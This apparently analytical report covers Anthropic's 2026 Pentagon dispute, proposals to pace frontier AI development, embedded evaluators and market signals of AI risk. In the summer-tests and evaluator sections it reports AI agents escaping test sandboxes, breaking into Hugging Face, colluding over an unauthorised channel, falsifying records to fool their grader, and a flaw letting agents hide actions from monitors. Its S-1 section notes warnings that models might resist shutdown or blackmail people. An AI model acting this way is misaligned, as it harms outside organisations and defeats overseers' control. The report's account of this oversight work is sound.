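That summer, officials used export controls, which the Commerce Department administers, to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks. There is no good evidence that this was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's lawsuits challenge the ban and the designations, not the export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of a model, although OpenAI had accepted a Pentagon deal.

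Worry about what the models could do is a simpler explanation for the suspension. In May, Michael called Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, "a separate national security moment". Other officials were discussing how to use Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. Bad relations may still have made officials quicker to restrict Anthropic, but sales lost during the suspension shouldn't count as a cost of its stand on weapons and surveillance.

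### What the stand cost

The smallest reasonable estimate of Anthropic's loss is the unspent part of the cancelled agreement. Assuming the Pentagon would have spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, about $140 million was still to come when the relationship broke down. That is roughly 0.4% of the approximately $33 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for 2026 before the year was over, and less than two days of what it expects to pay SpaceX for computing power from December.

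Other losses are larger but harder to check. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. In March Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It later estimated its lost business in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters and Al Jazeera. A company asking a court for urgent help has good reason to give a high figure, and no court has awarded Anthropic that sum. A loss of $3 billion would be about 9% of the 2026 revenue. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus for its share sale that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

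Anthropic grew enormously after the dispute, but better models and rising demand for AI would have brought growth either way. Nobody knows how much it would have earned if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so its growth doesn't show that its principles increased its revenue, though some admirers may conclude that they did. If it would have made $36 billion by accepting, refusing cost it $3 billion. If it would have made only $32 billion, the publicity brought in an extra $1 billion. The published revenue is the same in both cases, so it can't settle the question.

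Researchers could compare how much companies with Pentagon contracts buy from Anthropic with how much similar companies without them buy. A gap that opened in March would suggest how much business Anthropic lost because of the designation. The comparison would not show how many customers in both groups chose Claude because they admired the refusal.

The risk Amodei took on 26 February is better evidence of conviction than the final bill of $140 million. Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from every company affiliated with the military, which could have included its main suppliers of computing power. That would have been a much larger loss than $140 million. Anthropic may have expected to win in court, and it might have lost employees and customers by giving in, but its refusal is still strong evidence that it was sincere about these two limits.

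### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no such power over Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology endangers operations, even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

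As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander might have had to call a software company during an attack. Few armed forces would want to depend on that call, though Anthropic could reply that allowing exceptions is more flexible than refusing outright.

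Anthropic answers that declining to sell something isn't the same as making military decisions. Amodei accepted that those decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The maker of a product may also know better than the buyer where it fails. And a rule allowing every lawful use leaves much of the decision to the administration's own lawyers, at least until Congress or the courts say otherwise. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic adds that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

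The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, but a poor reason to make the Treasury stop using Claude or to forbid an aircraft maker from using it for payroll. If Congress passed limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, elected officials would set the rules and Anthropic would have less reason to write its own.

### Civil liberties or catastrophe

The two limits are mainly about privacy and military ethics. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target could kill a crowd of people without endangering humanity. They overlap somewhat with catastrophic risk, because both concern powerful systems acting with little human supervision or restraint. In an essay in January, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and a government that could watch everyone all the time might be almost impossible to remove. But the contract dispute did not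 concern extinction or whether Anthropic should train more powerful models.

Most of Anthropic's supporters didn't need to believe in catastrophic risk to take its side, either. The Cato Institute and a trade association can both oppose the government punishing a company for its opinions, even if they disagree about every AI safety bill.

Anthropic's opponents did use its warnings about catastrophe against it. In November the America First Policy Institute urged the full court not to rehear the case, citing the company's own statements about the threats from frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Hegseth had already accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. An executive who privately fears AI could reasonably conclude that saying so may later hurt her company in court or in Washington,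 which is the kind of pressure to stay silent that Kuran describes.

In the same month that Anthropic refused Hegseth and kept two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Of its commitments, that promise was the one most closely connected to catastrophic risk.

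## The dispute over slowing AI development in 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked all frontier developers to slow down together. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own less than seven months earlier, and AI systems under test had broken into other organisations' computers during the preceding summer. Several of his competitors supported him within hours, but President Trump rejected the idea within three days.

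| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for voluntary slowdowns |
| By 9 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
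| 15 October | Anthropic announces that outside evaluators have employee-level access |
| 12 November | Nvidia discloses that Jensen Huang has resigned |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside evaluators |
| 22 November | Pachocki proposes a common limit on AI capability |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay in training Anthropic's next model |

### What happened in the summer's tests

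In July OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. It ran the model as a large group of agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents began communicating with each other and broke into Hugging Face. They then altered records of their actions to deceive the program that graded them. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

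Anthropic had a similar problem. It disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI kept finding more cases, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

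The incidents showed that AI systems can escape their operators' control in practice, not only in thought experiments. They are also relevant to the disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy over whether people will have time to add safeguards as AI improves. Someone worried about AI risk could point out that hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack nobody asked for, and someone less worried could answer that people found out and were still able to fix the weaknesses.

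### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had signed the July statement in which AI companies' employees asked the government to prepare for a slowdown. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. In his resignation posts he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

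Coxon gave up his shares by resigning after four months at Anthropic, because employees don't own any until they have stayed for six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Waiting two more months would have been easy, so his resignation is better evidence of sincerity than his signature was. Coxon said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor but worried about what competition would make it do later, so his resignation isn't evidence that Anthropic had broken its own rules.

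Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Kuran's theory would predict this, and Coxon was in a position to hear such conversations. But he named nobody, and people who share a worry tend to talk about it with each other, so he may have heard more fear than was typical.

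### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that, within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved the same way could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

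He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, with access like an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety rules, and they report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast capability can grow unchecked, with government help where the law requires it.
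3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic promised to take the first step, which it could do alone. This step makes the second more practical, because a company is more likely to keep to a shared limit if independent people inside its competitors' offices can confirm that the competitors are doing the same.

The third step has four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modelled on the arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The columnist objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators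 could tell the difference, but only in countries that let them in.

The same column criticises the plan using a mathematical model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The players' choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control of AI would be, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. The model has four outcomes: both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up.

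The columnist thinks Amodei was preparing for the last outcome, because he wanted the United States to slow down and also to deny China advanced chips. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and losing chips doesn't have that effect. Amodei's essay had three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. The criticism of his emphasis is fair, but a follower with fewer chips needs longer to catch up, which would make a short American delay less risky even if the follower's attitude never changed.

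### Why he asked for antitrust relief

Competitors who agree to produce less can break American antitrust law. If three developers agreed not to train anything more powerful than their current models for six months, their customers would wait longer for better products and have less reason to switch companies. A court might treat the agreement as a cartel, even if all three companies agreed only because they feared an accident.

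Before Amodei's essay appeared, Lawfare had explained that a pause must be collective and verifiable to be useful, but that antitrust law might condemn a collective pause. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

A real cartel would want the same waiver, so its terms would matter. Permission to discuss training limits and test results, with officials present, would be much less open to abuse than permission to discuss release dates or customers. Antitrust law also doesn't prevent a company from acting alone, for example by delaying its own training or admitting evaluators.

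### Support from competitors

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported a form of pacing.

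Musk's version would not address most of Amodei's concerns. A developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Withholding a model from release protects the public from misuse but does little to stop it from escaping during a test.

### Objections from the industry and the president

Many objections were about who would benefit. David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, had said in August that Amodei wanted the equivalent of a DMV, the notoriously slow American office that issues driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed frontier developers and favoured smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost, according to Fortune (2026).

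The American Conservative called the September plan a cartel that would strangle new companies with rules only rich ones could afford. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint after Amodei proposed legislation in November. Le Pogam also thought Amodei had worried at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would be able to switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

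Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg also objected, as did the investor Michael Burry, the Block chief executive Jack Dorsey and Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks. The objectors' reasons ranged from market incentives to the advantage that limits would give incumbents.

Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. George Stigler had argued half a century earlier that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them. But Trump's question also weakens his own side's case, because if the rules would bankrupt Anthropic, Amodei wasn't asking for them out of greed.

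China's official reaction was also unfriendly, and neither of the two governments whose cooperation Amodei most needed had accepted his reasoning. Alberto quotes the newspaper Global Times as describing the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

### Whether commercial interest predicts the positions

A simple commercial theory would predict that leading developers favour common limits because these protect their position, trailing developers oppose them, and suppliers oppose anything that reduces orders. When Amodei published his essay, Alberto considered Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else.

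| Person | Business position | View of pacing | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Altman | Run the two leading developers | For | Yes |
| Hassabis | Runs the AI division of Google | For | No |
| Musk | Owns a developer behind the leaders and sells computing power to Anthropic | For withholding releases | Partly |
| Nadella | Sells computing power and runs a company with a large stake in OpenAI | For, in some form | Unclear |
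| Huang | Ran the largest seller of AI chips | Against | Yes |
| Zuckerberg | Runs a company with a developer behind the leaders | Against | Yes |
| Le Pogam | Runs an AI start-up | Against | Unclear |

The theory fits the evidence fairly well. Its clearest failure is the case of Hassabis, but he had only expressed support, which did not require Google to do anything. Musk's view also let his own researchers continue at full speed.

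The theory predicts much less about start-ups and venture investors. A slowdown would make a start-up wait longer for better models, but it would also delay frontier developers from offering the same product. A venture partner who owns part of OpenAI might welcome a limit that protects its lead, but one who has just funded a new competitor would not. Either could also dislike the delay because it lowers the fund's annual return. Burry, Dorsey and Arora don't run frontier developers, so the theory makes no firm prediction about them.

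Whether pacing favours incumbents also depends on the type of limit. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If nobody may go beyond the leader's current capability for a year, the second developer catches up after six months. But if everyone has to work at half speed, the second developer needs a year to reach that capability, so the lead lasts twice as long. A leader who wanted only to protect its position should therefore prefer a speed limit to a capability ceiling. Later in the autumn, Amodei proposed a speed limit and OpenAI proposed a ceiling.

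### What moved them

Amodei's concern predates the incidents, since he told the Senate in 2023 that people could misuse AI on a grand scale. The incidents are more likely to explain his urgency and the kind of remedy he chose. For example, embedded evaluators could investigate an unreleased model that misbehaves during a test, while a test just before release would come too late.

The incidents probably mattered more for Altman. His September 2024 essay didn't mention extinction, and he returned to the subject of danger in 2026, after agents at his own company had attacked another company. The attack gave him a reason to sound careful, whatever he privately thought. But Pachocki had already argued publicly for slowing down, so Altman wasn't just following Amodei.

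Pressure from employees is harder to separate from the incidents because it grew at the same time. Coxon resigned only a few days before Amodei's essay appeared. His resignation may have influenced when Amodei published, but Amodei had probably been working on a three-step plan for longer. Coxon himself thought that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American developers more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the incidents, were also the companies that promised to admit evaluators that week.

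Competition helps explain why nearly everyone asked for common limits and few offered to slow down alone, as the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors would predict. It doesn't fully explain the timing, since these companies had been racing for years.

The planned share sales could have either encouraged or discouraged warnings about AI risk. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already filed confidentially for a share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. A reputation for caution might attract some buyers, while a promise to develop products more slowly might put others off. If Amodei had wanted only to sell shares, he could have dropped the subject once they were trading. Instead, he published a second essay eleven days later, with a stricter legislative proposal.

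### Which evaluators got in

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as its embedded evaluator. Accenture was an odd choice for an independent check because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should do the job. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Tom's Guide says each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety.

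The arrangement with METR is much better. Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit that does narrower reviews, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

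The American Conservative also questions METR's independence, because some of its money came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. METR says it accepts no payment for assessing risks, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The connection is relevant, but METR's right to publish unwelcome findings is a stronger protection than a complete lack of personal connections, which would be hard to achieve in such a small field.

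OpenAI chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people working on this for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers' intentions, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice it.

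OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo's team that managers ignored a warning, but no document records the warning and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't report the warning. It can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions.

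If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any serious discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

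Altman had promised access like an employee's, and an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would struggle to do her job. OpenAI did start the programme, with respected evaluators, but has not fully kept that promise. Outsiders with restricted access can still find important problems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired the affected production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

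### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company blocked the most capable models' internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found several, and OpenAI fixed them. Training resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

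Anthropic had earlier written that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. OpenAI made those decisions itself. The pause was a sensible response to a security failure, but it was too short to give alignment research much time to catch up, and OpenAI didn't present it as the start of a general slowdown.

OpenAI also dropped plans to release the successor to GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it had launched in early September, after the successor did worse in safety tests. Withholding it cost OpenAI revenue, though a company might also withhold a poorly behaved model to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits.

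Anthropic made its largest move on 30 November, when it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protection, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). It also held back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest competitor, a six-week delay would halve its lead.

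Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* was skeptical of the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The prospectus for its share sale had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Anthropic had also released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so its customers had hardly noticed a slowdown. These are good reasons to be careful with the word "pause". But Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, because a false statement in the prospectus carries legal risk and METR's team could in principle check the dates from inside the company.

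Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, the latest on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Hassabis's support for pacing has had no visible effect on that schedule, though nobody outside Google can know what it would have released otherwise.

### A speed limit and a ceiling

Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable successors, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend.

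The effect depends on the length of the waiting period. In a hypothetical case, a company needs 60 days to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. Without a waiting period, models would arrive after 60, 90 and 105 days, and the number would grow without limit as day 120 approached. If each model had to wait 14 days before working on its successor, the company would finish 18 in the first year. It would finish five with a 60-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be less dramatic, because no company could keep halving the time forever and it could go on using older models during the wait, but a fixed delay does restrain a process that would otherwise keep getting faster.

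Amodei added that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, as thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In June 2025 he had accepted that a national law on openness could replace state laws. His position became stricter while his company became far more valuable, contrary to what many critics of the industry would expect.

Pachocki proposed a ceiling on capability, which developers would agree not to exceed until they could better understand and monitor their models. He suggested perplexity as one measure of capability. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which, assuming the usual natural logarithm, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the correct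 next piece a 50% probability would score 0.69.

On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (a typical probability of 37%) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40%). A more recent model, which scored about 0.76 (47%), began solving open mathematical problems. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

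A serious weakness of perplexity is that it can miss progress from later stages of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart, because most of the progress in between came from those later stages. A ceiling on perplexity alone would not have restricted that progress. Developers also test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledged such problems and wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements.

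Publishing the figures was a small sacrifice for OpenAI because it showed competitors where the company stood. Altman endorsed the idea of common limits, but Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a starting date, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, and he announced no agreement with another developer. By the end of November, coordination on pace consisted mainly of two published proposals, one from each of the leading companies, and neither proposal bound the other company.

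### Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia

Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and the company disclosed it the next day without giving a reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Five days later the board's chair said that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after disclosing personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. Some reports, including Financial Express' *Inside Nvidia's Jensen Huang Ouster* (2026), instead described his departure as a removal.

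The Wall Street Journal had reported that Nvidia's board was preparing to remove Jensen Huang, so he may have resigned because he expected to lose his job. Huang offered to return on 17 November, but the board said it did not intend to reinstate him, according to NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia had also opened an investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. None of the stated reasons concerned slowing AI development.

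He was a prominent opponent of pacing with direct access to Trump, and his departure took him out of the job that gave him his influence. Nvidia still sold the same products. Its quarterly sales had just doubled to $115.8 billion, and Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, promised that the company's ambition would not change.

The scandal is more relevant to another part of Amodei's plan, keeping advanced chips from China. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely through data centres abroad. The Justice Department's criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, became public the same day. Nvidia's board then set up a committee to oversee compliance with export controls. A politician could support these measures to compete harder with China and still want American developers to go as fast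 as possible. Nvidia's position on pacing would change only if a permanent successor were willing to accept later or smaller orders for its chips.

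## Share prices, securities filings and Anthropic's public offering

On Monday 14 September 2026, American stock markets opened for the first time since Dario Amodei asked frontier developers to slow down together. Shares in Broadcom, which designs AI chips, fell 4.8%, and shares in the security company CrowdStrike rose nearly 14%. These moves may not show how much investors worry about human extinction, because investors buy shares for what a company will earn and could not profit from predicting extinction correctly. Share prices can still seem better evidence of investors' beliefs than a poll or a signature, since investors lose money when they misjudge a share.

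### An event study of 14 September

An event study estimates the effect of news by comparing a share's return with the return expected from the wider market. Researchers call the difference the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day, and M is the return of a market index. β is the share's sensitivity to the market, so a share with a β of 1.5 usually moves 1.5% when the index moves 1%. α is the share's average return on days when the index doesn't move, and is normally close to zero. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier trading, often about a year of it, so that the event can't affect the estimates.

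Assume that α is zero for both companies and that β is 1.5 for Broadcom and 1.2 for CrowdStrike. If the index fell 1%, the formula predicts a fall of 1.5% for Broadcom, which leaves an abnormal return of −4.8 − (−1.5) = −3.3%. For CrowdStrike, the abnormal return is 14 − (−1.2) = 15.2%. Other index returns change the sizes but not the directions:

| Index return | Broadcom's abnormal return | CrowdStrike's abnormal return |
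|---|---|---|
| +1% | −6.3% | +12.8% |
| 0% | −4.8% | +14.0% |
| −1% | −3.3% | +15.2% |
| −2% | −1.8% | +16.4% |

The index would have had to fall 3.2% to account for all of Broadcom's loss.

Shares also move for no obvious reason. Suppose the part of Broadcom's daily return that the index doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. An abnormal return of 3.3% or more in either direction would then occur on about one day in five, so Broadcom's fall could easily be noise. CrowdStrike's rise would be far outside the normal range.

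Even so, the essay isn't the only possible cause. Altman and Musk had endorsed it over the weekend, Trump rejected the idea at about the same time, and Broadcom or CrowdStrike could have had news of its own. Broadcom's shareholders may have expected a slowdown to reduce chip orders, whether or not they believed AI could cause extinction. CrowdStrike's shareholders had a reason to welcome the essay, because Amodei had warned that AI agents could take over large numbers of computers, and frightened companies buy more security software.

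Fear of extinction is especially hard to detect with this method because it should lower nearly all share prices together. A simple formula values a share by dividing next year's payout by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate they expect. If investors require 7% and expect 3% growth, they divide by 4%. If the essay raised their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would divide by 4.1%, and the typical share would lose 2.4% of its value. But the index would also lose 2.4%, so the method would subtract the loss as an ordinary market movement.

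An event study can still measure which companies investors expect to gain or lose from AI, especially if it covers many companies. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang sorted companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do, and found that the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Researchers could also sort companies by how much they depend on fast AI progress, and compare their returns after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's November delay. That would show whether investors expected a slowdown that would cost companies money.

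### Interest rates and extinction

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use interest rates instead, because these should respond to a danger that everyone shares. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they argue that people have less reason to save if they expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest, so either expectation should raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation.

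A simplified version of the standard formula is:

r = ρ + x + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, x at zero, γ at 1 and growth at 1.5%, the rate is 2.5%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 4.5%. Growth of 10% a year, with no extinction risk, would raise it to 11%.

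A jump in real rates would therefore not show whether investors had become hopeful or frightened, but persistently low rates suggest that they expect neither outcome soon. In a January 2023 essay, an early version of the paper, the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. They also present evidence from many countries that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real rates, which supports the growth part of the argument. The extinction part is harder to test because no country has both faced such a risk and recorded its bond prices for long enough.

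Investors who believe in the danger also have little reason to correct the market. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $48 at a rate of 2.5% and $27 at 4.5%. Someone who expects extinction can bet against such bonds and make a large profit if other investors come to agree with her and rates rise. If they don't agree before the catastrophe, she never gets a profit she can spend. Low rates could mean that investors disbelieve the warnings, or that nobody has found a good way to profit from believing them.

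In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied shorter periods, measuring American bond yields around AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. By the reasoning above, investors had lowered their growth expectations, or their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or enormous wealth.

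This is surprising if a release is simply evidence of progress, but prices respond to the difference between news and expectations, so an impressive model can disappoint people who expected more. The sample is small, and inflation reports and central bank decisions often move yields too. All the releases came before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so the results don't show how bond investors reacted to the incidents of 2026.

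### What Anthropic told investors

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It published a version on 26 October.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But length is poor evidence of concern, since the second-longest section in her comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that few people consider a threat to humanity.

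More unusually, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan notes that it acknowledged the same concern "within our organization". It warned that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

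The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that these warnings carry more weight than Amodei's essays because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. This is partly right, since Anthropic would have been reckless to invent a risk. But shareholders usually sue over dangers that a company hid or played down, not ones it exaggerated. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list extinction as a risk even if the executives think it very unlikely, and the company gives up little by including the warning.

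In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic played down the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company. He points out that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the alignment of its models mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. A statement that AI "could" pose an existential risk does not distinguish a 25% chance from one in a million.

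Mowshowitz also concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic would not pace its development alone. In his reading, it would admit outside evaluators but accept other restraints only if they applied to the whole industry. Five weeks later, Anthropic postponed training its next model without waiting for anyone else. This went further than its position required, though it still hadn't promised to do so again.

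The most revealing part of Anthropic's S-1 concerns AI that helps to build its successors. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June account of its progress, uses "closing the loop" for the stage at which AI agents can build and train new models themselves. Mowshowitz describes closing the loop as the core of the business plan in the S-1, where Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't reach that stage.

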